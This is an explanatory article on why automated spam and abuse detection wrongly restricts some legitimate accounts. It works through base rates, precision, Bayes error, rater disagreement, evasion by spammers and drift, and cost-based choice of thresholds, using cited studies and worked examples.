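# False positives in automated spam and abuse detection: why platforms accept some wrongly restricted accounts

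## What counts as a false positive, and how does a score become a restriction?

Social networks, marketplaces, job boards and email services use automated systems to detect spam, fake accounts, scams and other abuse, and to restrict the accounts behind it. A false positive is a legitimate account or post that such a system treats as abusive. It leads to a wrongful restriction if the platform acts on the mistake and someone who broke no rule loses access, reach or a feature. The opposite error, a false negative, is an abusive account or post that the system lets through.

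Platforms automate this work because of its volume. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and against 1.1 billion in the fourth. The UK's communications regulator, in Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), describes human review as the usual step between detection and removal, but notes that automatic removal is common for spam. The same volume turns rare errors into many errors. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, an account of a system that Meta built to choose its responses to abuse, write that even the best known classifier will make thousands to millions of mistakes when a large network runs it on every account or action. (A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, here abusive and benign, usually after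 learning from past examples.)

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), which describes a detection system at Facebook, defines an abusive account as any account that violates the network's written policies. Whether an account is a false positive therefore depends on the platform's rules, and an account wrongly flagged on one platform could be correctly flagged on another.

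### From signals to a score

A hypothetical student moves into a university residence, opens an account on a social network and spends the first evening sending friend requests to sixty people on her course. She then posts the same link, to a petition about rents, in a dozen groups, all without breaking any rule.

The platform's records show an account a few hours old with a high rate of requests. Two hundred other accounts use the same IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet), because her whole residence shares it. A separate classifier that reads posts has given the link she repeated a middling probability of being spam. These are all standard inputs. The list in Wilson and colleagues includes account age, request frequency, the number of accounts on an IP address and content scores, along with browser type and any earlier action against the account. Each signal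 has an innocent explanation in her case, but a script running fake accounts from one machine would leave much the same traces.

Some systems also use data about an account's neighbours in the network. The one that Xu and colleagues describe extracts more than 20,000 features per account, many of them from these neighbours. An attacker can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but has much less control over how many its friends send.

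The classifier condenses all this into a score, and a higher score means that the account is more likely to be abusive. The threshold is the score above which the platform acts. Gangula, Alluri and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Job Platforms from Non-Genuine Applications Using Layered Detection and Anomaly Modeling*, describe a small and complete example from the job site Indeed, where the thing scored is a single application session. The system uses six signals:

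- whether the clicks came from a genuine browser;
- whether the session touched a hidden form field that no human could see;
- a trust score from Google's reCAPTCHA service;
- the rate of applications per minute;
- the rate per hour;
- the time before the applicant opened the preview page.

The model uses these to compute a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds divide that range into three bands. Sessions in the lowest band pass. Those in the middle band also pass, but the system logs and tags them. An applicant whose session falls in the top band has to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, before the application goes through. Scoring must take no more than 30 milliseconds, and if the scoring service fails, applications proceed unchecked.

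Indeed's model scores how unusual a session is. It did not learn from examples labeled genuine or fake, because nobody can label tens of millions of applications a week by hand. A person who applies for jobs in an unusual way can therefore get a high score without resembling any known abuser.

Platforms respond differently to a high score. LinkedIn, quoted in Social Media Today, describes a similar three-way split at sign-up: low-risk attempts go through at once, medium-risk ones require proof that a real person is behind them, and high-risk ones are refused. The same top-band score would delay our student by a few seconds on Indeed but prevent them from opening an account on LinkedIn.

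### What a platform can do to an account

Wilson and colleagues list nine possible responses, from doing nothing to permanently revoking access. The mildest responses, such as a warning or a strike on the author's record, take nothing away at first. But strikes add up, and YouTube removes a channel that gets three within 90 days. The responses that take something away run roughly as follows, with details from *Our range of enforcement options*, a public list from the social network X.

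- Reduced reach. The post stays up, but the platform ranks it lower, drops it from search and recommendations, or shows it only on the author's own profile.
- A challenge. The user has to solve a CAPTCHA or confirm a phone number or email address. On X, an account locked in this way also disappears from other people's follower counts until its owner completes the check.
- Removal of a post. X hides the post and bars the author from posting again until the author deletes it or appeals.
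- Loss of a feature. In X's read-only mode the user can read timelines but cannot post, repost or like. Payments belong here too, for people who earn money from their posts.
- Temporary suspension from the service.
- A permanent ban.

Soft actions are responses short of a ban, such as a CAPTCHA, a phone check or a temporary hold. The order above follows how much the user loses, which differs from how much the user notices. A banned person knows about the ban, but some sanctions cannot be detected by the person affected. Leerssen calls these "shadow banning" in the legal analysis *An end to shadow banning* and connects them with techniques such as demotion and delisting. X acknowledges something similar in its help page *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited*, where it explains that a post may not appear because its systems identified it as spam.

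The Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons for limiting the visibility of their content, or for restricting their payments, service or account, when the stated ground is that the content is illegal or breaks the terms. It exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is more or less spam. A platform that mistakes a post for bulk commercial spam is therefore likely to conclude, also wrongly, that it owes the author no explanation.

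### Four outcomes

An account is either abusive or legitimate, and the system either restricts it or leaves it alone. That gives four cases.

| | Abusive account | Legitimate account |
|---|---|---|
| System restricts it | True positive | False positive |
| System leaves it alone | False negative | True negative |

Four measures come out of this table. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are abusive before any classifier runs: the left column as a share of everything. Recall is the share of abusive accounts that the system catches, so it concerns the left column only. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that the system wrongly flags, and concerns the right column only. Precision runs along the top row: of the accounts that the system restricted, it is the share that were in fact abusive. (For its enforcement overall, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement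 Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.)

The false positive rate and precision both describe wrongful restrictions, and people often confuse them. The false positive rate is a legitimate user's chance of being restricted. Precision is the share of restricted accounts that were actually abusive, so one minus precision is the share that belong to innocent people. It is not always clear which measure a published figure refers to. Gangula and colleagues report that Indeed's system flags about 4% of traffic and keeps its false positive rate below 5%. If that meant 5% of legitimate sessions, the limit would be almost meaningless, because a system that flags 4% of all traffic is unlikely to flag 5% of the legitimate part. The figure probably means the share of flagged sessions that were legitimate, which is one minus precision. The Digital Services Act requires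 platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated tools, but the article does not specify which rate.

In a hypothetical but plausible example, a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 1 million (1%) are abusive and 99 million are legitimate. Its classifier can run at a loose threshold, which restricts more accounts, or at a strict one.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
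|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Abusive accounts restricted | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Abusive accounts missed | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Legitimate accounts restricted | 495,000 | 19,800 |
| Precision | 64.5% | 96.8% |

The strict threshold restricts 475,200 fewer legitimate users but leaves 300,000 more abusers active. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show.

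### Why a small rate can mean many people

At the loose threshold, the false positive rate is 0.5%, so 199 of every 200 legitimate users are not restricted. The system still restricts 495,000 people who did nothing wrong, and they make up more than a third of everyone it restricts.

The cause is the base rate. For each abusive account on this platform there are 99 legitimate ones. The system catches 0.9 of the one abusive account, on average, and 0.5% of the 99 legitimate ones, which is about another 0.5 of an account. Written out, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

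precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, (1 − b) is close to 1, so the second term in the denominator is negligible only if f is tiny.

The classic statement of this point in computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), an article about software that raises an alarm when someone breaks into a computer system. It opens with a medical test that is "99% accurate", meaning it gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick people who correctly do. The fallacy is to judge the test result without considering the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

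Axelsson then supposes a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even with perfect recall, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 leaves a third of the alarms false. Lowering recall to 70% reduces precision only from about 66% to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to around 2%. The false alarm rate therefore affects precision much more than recall does. Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms that were usually false. On a platform that restricts accounts automatically, there may be no officer to become sceptical of the alarms, and a false alarm directly harms the account holder.

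A classifier that is "99% accurate" in Axelsson's sense would do badly on the example platform. It would catch 990,000 of the million abusive accounts but also restrict 1% of the 99 million legitimate ones, which is another 990,000, so its precision would be 50%. Accuracy can also mean the share of all accounts that the system gets right, but that measure is even less useful here, because a platform with no abuse detection would score 99%. The loose threshold scores 99.4% and the strict one 99.6%, although the loose one restricts 475,200 more legitimate accounts.

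Precision depends on the base rate, and real base rates differ from the invented 1%. Meta estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. At a base rate of 4%, the loose threshold's precision would rise from 64.5% to 88%. At 0.1%, which is plausible for some rarer kind of abuse, it would fall to 15%. The classifier would distinguish the two groups equally well in all three cases.

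For the same reason, precision measured on a test set may not hold in live use. Engineers often test on equal numbers of abusive and benign accounts; Xu and colleagues used 30,000 of each in their offline evaluation. On such a sample, the loose threshold would have a measured precision of 99.4% unless engineers reweighted the result to match the real population. Xu and colleagues also report a more informative figure from production, where human reviewers labelled a random sample of the accounts the system had classified as abusive. Over a month, precision never fell below 97%.

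### Errors, unpopular rules and hijacked accounts

People who say that a platform wrongly banned them may be describing any of three situations, and only one is a false positive.

The student with the petition is a genuine false positive. She broke no rule, but the classifier gave her account too high a score. A better classifier or a higher threshold would have avoided the restriction.

By contrast, if Facebook removes a personal profile that someone opened for a dog, the system has applied the rule correctly, though the owner may be baffled and annoyed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines fake accounts to include accounts created with malicious intent and personal profiles that represent a business, an organisation or a non-human entity "such as a pet". The remedy would be to change the rule or explain it better, and Wilson and colleagues note that some users do not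 know the policy and could learn it. Reduced reach is harder to classify. Ofcom reports that some services deliberately demote "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking a rule without doing so. The system is then working as its designers intended, even though the user who loses reach has broken no rule.

The hardest case to classify is the hijacked account. A thief steals a password and uses the account to send phishing links to the owner's friends, and the platform shuts the account down. The classifier correctly detected abuse, and Xu and colleagues count a real account under an attacker's control as abusive. Facebook, however, handles compromised and fake accounts through separate enforcement systems with separate appeals. The owner has done nothing wrong but still loses the account. A stricter threshold would avoid the restriction only by leaving the thief in control for longer.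 The owner needs a way to prove whose account it is, and the phone or email check that X uses works only if the thief has not changed those details.

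## Why can no platform get the error rate to zero?

A platform that has to judge behaviour or unfamiliar content cannot bring false positives and false negatives to zero at the same time. It could eliminate false positives by restricting nobody, but on the example platform of 100 million accounts, that would leave a million abusers active. Restricting everybody would eliminate false negatives but lock out 99 million people who did nothing wrong. There are several causes, and platforms can do more about some than others.

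### Legitimate and abusive accounts that look the same

If a spammer's script opens an account whose signals exactly match those of the student with the petition, the classifier gives both accounts the same score, because it computes the score only from those signals. Any threshold will therefore restrict both accounts or neither.

A simplified example shows how many errors this makes unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 accounts open in one evening, 9,000 legitimate and 1,000 abusive, and the platform's signals sort them into three patterns. The student's account is one of the 60 in the bottom row.

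| Pattern | Legitimate | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Few friend requests | 8,600 | 50 |
| Many requests, no repeated link | 340 | 150 |
| Many requests and a repeated link | 60 | 800 |

A threshold can fall in four places.

| Policy | Legitimate accounts restricted | Abusive accounts missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrict the bottom row | 60 | 200 | 260 |
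| Restrict the bottom two rows | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Restrict everybody | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

The lowest possible error rate with these signals is 2.6%, or 260 errors in 10,000 decisions. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. It is the sum of the smaller number in each row (50 + 150 + 60) divided by the number of accounts. No classifier using the same signals can do better, because nothing distinguishes the accounts within a row. Tossing a coin for each account in the bottom row would, on average, spare 30 of the 60 legitimate users but also release 400 spammers. The calculation counts both kinds of error equally. A platform that considered wrongful restrictions worse might choose a different row of the second table, but no row has zeros in both columns.

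But a new signal can lower the floor. Suppose the platform lets people confirm a university email address, and 50 of the 60 legitimate users in the bottom row do so, along with 10 of the 800 spammers. The platform can now restrict only the unconfirmed accounts in that row, which reduces the errors there from 60 to 20 (10 spammers missed and 10 legitimate users wrongly restricted).

Facebook's Deep Entity Classification was a very large attempt of this kind, with 20,000 features per account. It dealt with accounts that had got past simpler defences. Xu and colleagues, who say many of these accounts "closely resemble real users", estimate that it cut the number of abusive accounts on the network by a further 27%. It still left a good deal of overlap between abusive and legitimate accounts. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Levy and Robinson, technical directors at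 the British agencies GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre, note that at a precision of 95% its recall was only 50%. Some of that shortfall may come from the model rather than the signals. Nobody can calculate the Bayes error of a real platform, because that would require the true number of legitimate and abusive accounts behind every combination of 20,000 features, and most combinations occur once or never.

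### Cases with no agreed right answer

In the toy case, every account was either legitimate or abusive. That assumption is reasonable for fake accounts run by scripts, because whether a script runs an account is a matter of fact, even if the platform can't observe it. Other rules require judgement. If a man replies "you should be ashamed of yourself" to forty posts by the same local councillor in a week, some reviewers would call this harassment and others would call it politics, so a classifier trained on their verdicts has no agreed answer to learn.

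In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues measured how much this matters for comments and other content, though not for accounts. Their largest dataset holds 1.8 million online comments, each rated as toxic or not by 4 to 10 people. Engineers usually treat the majority vote as the truth. By that standard, the best published classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.95, meaning it had a 95% chance of ranking a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one (50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect).

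Gordon and colleagues compared classifiers with the individual raters instead. To separate real disagreement from slips of attention, they used about 100,000 repeat ratings, in which people judged the same comment again. From these they estimated how often people depart from their own usual opinion, and they removed that noise. Then they tested a hypothetical perfect classifier, one that always reproduces the majority vote. Against the raters' settled opinions it scored only 0.73, with a precision of 77% and a recall of 49%. Across the comments it flagged, about 23% of the settled opinions were that the comment was fine.

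In the same test, the highest possible accuracy on other tasks ranged from 99.7% for deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses to 62.6% for judging whether an article was credible. It was 91.1% for naming the object in a small picture and 79.5% for rating adult content.

Expertise and clearer definitions help less than one might hope. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum whose experienced moderators disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts, and another in which giving raters a definition of hate speech hardly improved their agreement. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects further results, among them a study of researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech. Their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. In *Designing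 Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some disagreement. At a conference of moderation specialists that Masnick (2019) describes in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt, the attendees considered eight cases and did not agree unanimously on any of them. (Unanimity in a whole conference is a demanding test.)

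Toxicity is probably close to the worst case, and the figures shouldn't be applied to spam or fake accounts. But the rules on those are vague in places too. Luu's *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* includes spam and fraud among the policies that large platforms cannot get agreement on. It illustrates the problem with a game by David Turner in which players apply the rule "no vehicles in the park" to a short series of cases and reach different answers. People can disagree in the same way about whether a dozen posts of one petition are spam.

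A platform can settle such questions by adopting a procedure. Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains how the company measures the accuracy of its content removals, says that two people may review a sampled item and that a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Every sampled item then gets a label, and a false positive can be defined as a decision that this procedure would reverse. But being outvoted doesn't prove a reviewer wrong, and the user may well agree with that reviewer. A platform also can't have three people review every decision, so for nearly all accounts it doesn't even know what the procedure would decide.

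### Abusers who copy ordinary users

Spammers change their behaviour to avoid detection. For example, if a network's rate limit blocks accounts that send more than 50 friend requests an hour, a spammer who works this out will send 49, as an enthusiastic new user might. Xu and colleagues note that abusers also adapt to classifiers, sometimes quickly, by learning to mimic real accounts.

Mimicry by spammers harms legitimate users whose own behavior hasn't changed. In the toy case, suppose half of the 800 spammers in the bottom row notice that repeated links get accounts restricted, and stop repeating them. The middle row now holds 340 legitimate accounts and 550 abusive ones. If the platform still restricts only the bottom row, it makes 660 errors. Its best policy is now to restrict both rows, which reduces the total to 450 errors. But this also restricts the 340 legitimate accounts in the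 middle row, raising the number of wrongful restrictions from 60 to 400.

Copying legitimate users has drawbacks for abusers, so they stop before the two groups become identical. A spammer who posts fewer links reaches fewer people. One who tries to blend in by befriending real users accumulates a conspicuous number of rejected requests. Xu and colleagues saw no sign during their evaluation that abusers had adapted to the features drawn from an account's neighbours.

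Hijacking gets around even that defence, because a stolen account comes with real friends and years of ordinary activity. Only a break in the owner's habits might give the thief away. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) describes COMPA, a system that looks for such breaks. It profiles each account by seven features of its past messages, including the usual hours of posting, the application used, the language, the topics and the websites linked. When thieves took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 and announced an explosion at the White House, they posted through the Twitter website, though the agency's staff normally used a publishing tool, and they left out the customary link to a full story. COMPA would have caught the message, though a more careful thief could have added a link.

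But owners break their own habits too. Egele and colleagues checked the latest message from each of 64,368 randomly chosen Twitter users and found that 4% were out of character, a rate they considered far too high for practical use. Their system, COMPA, would have flagged 47 of 100 messages from The Guardian's account, probably because several people with different habits ran it.

For ordinary users, COMPA therefore acted only when it found a group of similar messages, many of them out of character for their senders. The share that had to be out of character fell from 77% in a group of ten to 10% in a group of 144 or more. COMPA then treated every account in the group as hijacked, including those whose message fitted their habits. On Twitter data from 2011, it flagged 343,229 accounts, of which 12,382 (3.6%) were false positives. It also missed roughly 4% of hijacked accounts. These figures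 are old, and current systems have far more data than the public messages COMPA used, but its design still shows the tradeoff between the two kinds of error. Grouping made false alarms rarer, but it meant COMPA would miss a hijacker who took over one ordinary account and posted one original message.

### Behaviour that changes after training

Platforms train a classifier on past accounts and use it on current ones. Engineers call the differences that develop between the two "drift", which can occur even without an attacker. For example, a retired teacher who has posted twice a month for six years might, on the night a flood hits her town, post a fundraising link in thirty groups and write to two hundred people. If the training data contain few floods and many hijacked accounts, the classifier will probably give her a high abuse score.

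New products have the same effect. Games and running apps often post ready-made messages on behalf of their users. The first such post is out of character for the sender and nearly identical to thousands of others, which is the pattern COMPA looked for. In their Facebook data, Egele and colleagues found that a few popular applications caused a large number of false positives. They removed the six most popular, including the game *Mafia Wars*, and suggested that an administrator could exempt such applications by hand, about three a year, though someone would first have to notice each one.

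Levy and Robinson describe how people who abuse children online change their methods after a platform adds a feature or a safety measure, or after the police arrest one of them. The platform often can't see the new behaviour until a user reports it, an arrested offender explains it, or someone sends an image the platform has already identified. A platform that retrains often will make fewer of these errors, but it can't remove them all, because examples of a new behaviour exist only after people have started behaving that way.

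### Rare errors at large scale

Masnick makes the best-known argument that content moderation at scale "is impossible to do well". He notes that Facebook users were uploading 350 million photos a day. If the company handled 99.9% of them correctly, it would still make 350,000 mistakes a day, and a journalist who went looking could easily find some.

The arithmetic is right, and it applies to accounts too. On the example platform, a false positive rate of 0.5% meant 495,000 wrongful restrictions. But the rate is above zero because of overlap, disagreement, mimicry and drift, which would cause errors on a forum with 500 members too. A small forum can correct for them with a moderator who knows the members and considers each case, but a large platform can't. Masnick similarly argues that large platforms have to work by general rules, which leave little room for context.

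Masnick's conclusion is also stronger than his argument supports. He compares it to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a mathematical result about voting systems, but acknowledges that he has not formalised it. His reasons show that a large platform will always make many mistakes and annoy many people. Whether that counts as moderating badly depends on the standard, and a platform that made 35,000 mistakes a day would be doing much better than one that made 350,000.

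### A task where errors come close to zero

Detection that matches known images avoids most of this. PhotoDNA, for example, finds copies of known images of child sexual abuse. It reduces each picture to a short fingerprint, designed to survive common changes such as resizing, and compares it with the fingerprints of images that experts have already examined. Levy and Robinson report that in large-scale private testing, PhotoDNA recognised more than 99% of the images it was supposed to find, with a false positive rate of around 1 in 50 billion. If that rate applies to each photo, Masnick's 350 million uploads a day would produce one false match about every 143 days.

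So operating at scale doesn't always produce many mistakes. PhotoDNA can be this accurate because it only checks whether a picture is a copy of a listed image, and innocent photos almost never share a fingerprint with one. People have already made the harder judgement of whether each listed image shows abuse. But PhotoDNA cannot recognise a new image, and its 99% figure covers only copies of listed images, which may be a small part of the abuse on a service.

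Even this result has limits, because the test was private and nobody was trying to fool the program. Levy and Robinson say that researchers found it fairly easy to make harmless images that set off a similar system, Apple's NeuralHash. They also say that the process for reporting child abuse images rests on the assumption that every automated detector has some false positives, which is why a moderator, a child protection organisation and the police normally each make their own check.

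Spam filters can match copies too, and a message identical to a known scam is safe to block. Spammers respond by varying the copies, such as by adding a different code to the end of each link. COMPA dealt with this by ignoring the ends of links. But on YouTube and Facebook, the end of the link identifies the page, so two people sharing unrelated videos would have seemed to be sharing the same thing, and Egele and colleagues had to leave links to both sites out of the comparison. Whenever a filter loosens its matching to catch altered copies, it also catches some innocent material, and once the matching is loose enough, the filter is again estimating how similar two messages are.

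Platforms can't check behaviour against a list, because no list covers every way of sending sixty friend requests and records whether the sender meant well. Levy and Robinson compare PhotoDNA with Facebook's account classifier, and argue that the classifier's approach would do even worse on child abuse, where offenders are far rarer than spammers and leave fewer traces in the network.

### Errors that a platform could have avoided

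We can't tell from this how many of a platform's actual mistakes were unavoidable. An error is avoidable here if the platform could remove it while missing little or no additional abuse. In the toy case, the minimum was 260 errors. Suppose a faulty update also restricts 500 accounts at random from the top row, where almost everyone is legitimate. About 497 of them belong to people who broke no rule. Undoing the update would remove those 497 errors and let about three more abusers through, so the errors were avoidable.

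Software bugs are the clearest source of wrongful bans. In 2026, the chat service Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 people over harmless pictures such as chessboards. The company said a bug kept accounts banned when human review should have cleared them (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

Errors from weak models and poor data are harder to separate from the unavoidable ones, but figures from Gordon and colleagues allow a rough estimate for toxic comments. They tested a real classifier alongside their perfect one. At almost the same recall (about half), 49% of the real classifier's flags were wrong by the raters' settled opinions, compared with 23% of the perfect one's. Disagreement among people therefore accounts for a little under half of the real classifier's false flags. Better models and training data could remove some of the rest, though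 surely not all, since no program will perfectly predict a majority vote from the text of a comment.

Thin staffing also contributes to errors. Levy and Robinson remark that a few companies "strangely omit" the moderator's check before they report a suspected image of child abuse. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's automated moderation has been deleting accounts by mistake and that users can often appeal only to another AI system. An automated appeal that relies on the same signals as the original decision will tend to repeat its mistakes, since the student and the spammer still look alike.

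Careful and careless platforms both make errors, so a platform can't defend itself just by saying that no system is perfect. Masnick, whose article companies might quote in their defence, says this is no argument against their doing better. To excuse a particular group of errors, a platform has to show that, with the information it had or could reasonably have collected, preventing them would have let through enough extra abuse to do more harm than the errors did.

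Whether a wrongful restriction is avoidable depends partly on how much human review a platform pays for. A person who opened the student's link would see a petition about rents and clear her in a minute. A classifier that has only those signals can't avoid restricting her, but the platform could by paying someone to check.

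## Where should the threshold go if the costs are known?

A platform that can't avoid both kinds of error has to decide which one to risk for each account. If it knows the cost of each error, it can calculate the best threshold with a few lines of algebra.

Let p be the probability that an account is abusive, C_FP the cost of a wrongful restriction and C_FN the cost of missing an abuser. Restricting the account is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Restricting is at least as cheap when

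(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the platform should restrict when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard derivation, which also allows correct decisions to have costs. If only errors have costs, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 if they are equal, 0.9 if a wrongful restriction is nine times as bad as a missed abuser, and 0.25 if it is a third as bad.

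The 10,000 accounts that opened in one evening show how the rule works. Of the 860 accounts in the student's row (many requests and a repeated link), 800 were abusive, so p is 0.93. In the middle row p is 0.31, and in the top row it is below 0.01. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the platform restricts only the accounts in the student's row, the policy that produced the fewest errors (260). A platform that considered a wrongful restriction 20 times as bad would have a threshold of 0.952. It would restrict nobody, so the student and the 800 abusive accounts in her row would all remain active.

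### Scores that don't mean what they say

The rule works only if the classifier's score is a real probability, and many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 95% of the accounts scoring 0.95 are abusive. Suppose a platform considers a wrongful restriction 19 times as bad as a missed abuser and sets its threshold at 0.95, but only 70% of the accounts with that score are abusive. At that score it restricts 30 legitimate users for every 70 abusers, which makes sense only if a wrongful restriction is at most about 2.3 times as bad as a missed abuser, far below the platform's own figure of 19.

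Overconfidence of this kind is common. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag about 1,400 prompts, comments and other texts, but not accounts. Roughly half of the texts were harmful. All six models were more confident in their answers than their accuracy justified. They were fairly small open models, well behind the best current ones.

A correction called temperature scaling cut the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) by a factor of between 2.8 and 6 across the six models. It converts each probability to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), divides by a single number fitted to labelled examples, and converts back. The fitted numbers ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a raw score of 0.999 becomes about 0.68. The correction didn't change any decisions, because the models flagged whatever scored above 0.5 and scaling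 leaves 0.5 unchanged, but it would have changed decisions at a threshold of 0.95.

A score can also be calibrated for the wrong population. If half the accounts in a test sample are abusive, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. On the example platform, where 1% of accounts are abusive, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence gives odds of 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. Elkan proves the general formula for this adjustment. The formula assumes that the two populations differ only in their base rate, so abusive accounts look the same in both, and so do legitimate accounts.

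These repairs work only if the classifier ranks cases sensibly. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) finds that 99.8% of the scores from a moderation model that reasons in words before giving a verdict are 0 or 1, and rescaling can't separate items with the same score. When the false positive rate had to stay within 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Cost ratios in early spam filters

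*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) applied this reasoning to spam. The researchers' filter classed a message as junk only if the probability exceeded 99.9%. They doubted that the probabilities were accurate, because their classifier, naive Bayes, treats each feature of a message as independent evidence. If "free" and "money" usually occur together, the classifier counts one clue twice and pushes the score towards 0 or 1. After looking at the scores, they decided that 99.9% was still reasonable. Elkan recommends setting the threshold more systematically, by finding through experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. This is possible because naive Bayes tends to rank cases correctly.

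In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues explained the cost ratio behind the 99.9% threshold and asked when a lower threshold would be enough. If blocking a real message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the threshold is λ / (1 + λ). They considered three cases.

| What happens to a blocked message | Cost ratio (λ) | Threshold |
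|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes it | 999 | 0.999 |
| The filter returns it and asks the sender to re-send it to a private address | 9 | 0.9 |
| The same, ignoring the sender's extra work | 1 | 0.5 |

The ratio is high because one error was much worse than the other. Deleting a spam message by hand takes a second or two, but a real message that the filter deletes might be a job offer, and the recipient never learns that it existed.

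A ratio of 999 is hard to satisfy. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested their filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. One version, with a threshold of 0.999, caught 74% of the spam with a precision of 99.4%. It blocked two real messages and let 126 spam messages through. Counting each blocked message as 999 missed spam messages, its errors were equivalent to missing 2,124 spam messages, compared with 481 if there had been no filter. Another version blocked no real messages and did better than no filter, but only when it used one particular number of words as evidence. They concluded that at this ratio the filter was "not safe enough to use". At ratios of 1 and 9, it was clearly worth having.

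Comparisons of filters can easily leave out the option of using no filter. Hu calculates which of the six language models has the lowest cost at different base rates and cost ratios. When at most 5% of content is harmful, the lowest-cost model is OLMo-2-7B, which wrongly flags about 10% of harmless items and misses 54% of harmful ones. But if both errors cost the same, Hu's formula gives that model a cost of 0.12 per item at a 5% base rate, compared with 0.05 for flagging nothing.

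A spam folder, like the request to re-send, makes the mistake recoverable. It lowers the cost ratio more when people check it more often. Suppose that losing a message for good costs 999, finding it in the folder costs 9, and recipients find 95% of misfiled messages in time. The average cost is then 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 999, or 58.5, and the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.983. Most of the remaining cost comes from the 5% of messages that nobody finds in time. A banned account can't be recovered in a similar way unless the platform provides a remedy, such as an appeal that a person reads.

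### The rule on the example platform

On the platform with 100 million accounts, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 300,000 more abusers and restricts 475,200 more legitimate users. The move pays only if

300,000 × C_FN > 475,200 × C_FP

that is, if a missed abuser costs more than about 1.58 times as much as a wrongful restriction. If the two cost the same, the strict threshold is better. If a missed abuser costs twice as much, the loose one is.

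Compared with doing nothing, the strict threshold catches 600,000 abusers and restricts 19,800 legitimate users, so it is worthwhile unless a wrongful restriction is more than about 30 times as bad as a missed abuser. Staff who disagree about whether it is 2 or 20 times as bad can still agree on the strict threshold, which is the best of the three options in both cases. A real platform can choose among many more thresholds, so each would be best over a narrower range of ratios, but a rough estimate of the ratio is often enough to rule out most of them.

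### When nobody can name the costs

*On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* says that the costs of the two errors are difficult to quantify and may vary by situation, which is why most spam filters have an adjustable threshold. Without a cost ratio, platforms usually set the threshold by limiting one of the error measures, and Wilson and colleagues mention two ways to do this. With a precision floor, the platform chooses the lowest threshold at which at least, say, 85% of restricted accounts are abusive. With a false positive cap, it chooses the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 0.1% of legitimate accounts are restricted.

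Statisticians call the second method Neyman-Pearson classification, after the two founders of a similar approach to hypothesis testing. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) defines it as minimizing misses while keeping the false positive rate under a chosen limit.

They also show that the obvious way to cap the false positive rate fails about half the time. In each of 1,000 artificial data sets, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the false positive rate in the sample at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. The rate in a sample is as likely to be below the true rate as above it, so a threshold that only just meets the cap in the sample leaves no margin for error. They recommend choosing a stricter threshold, so that the true rate has only a small chance,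 such as 5%, of exceeding the cap.

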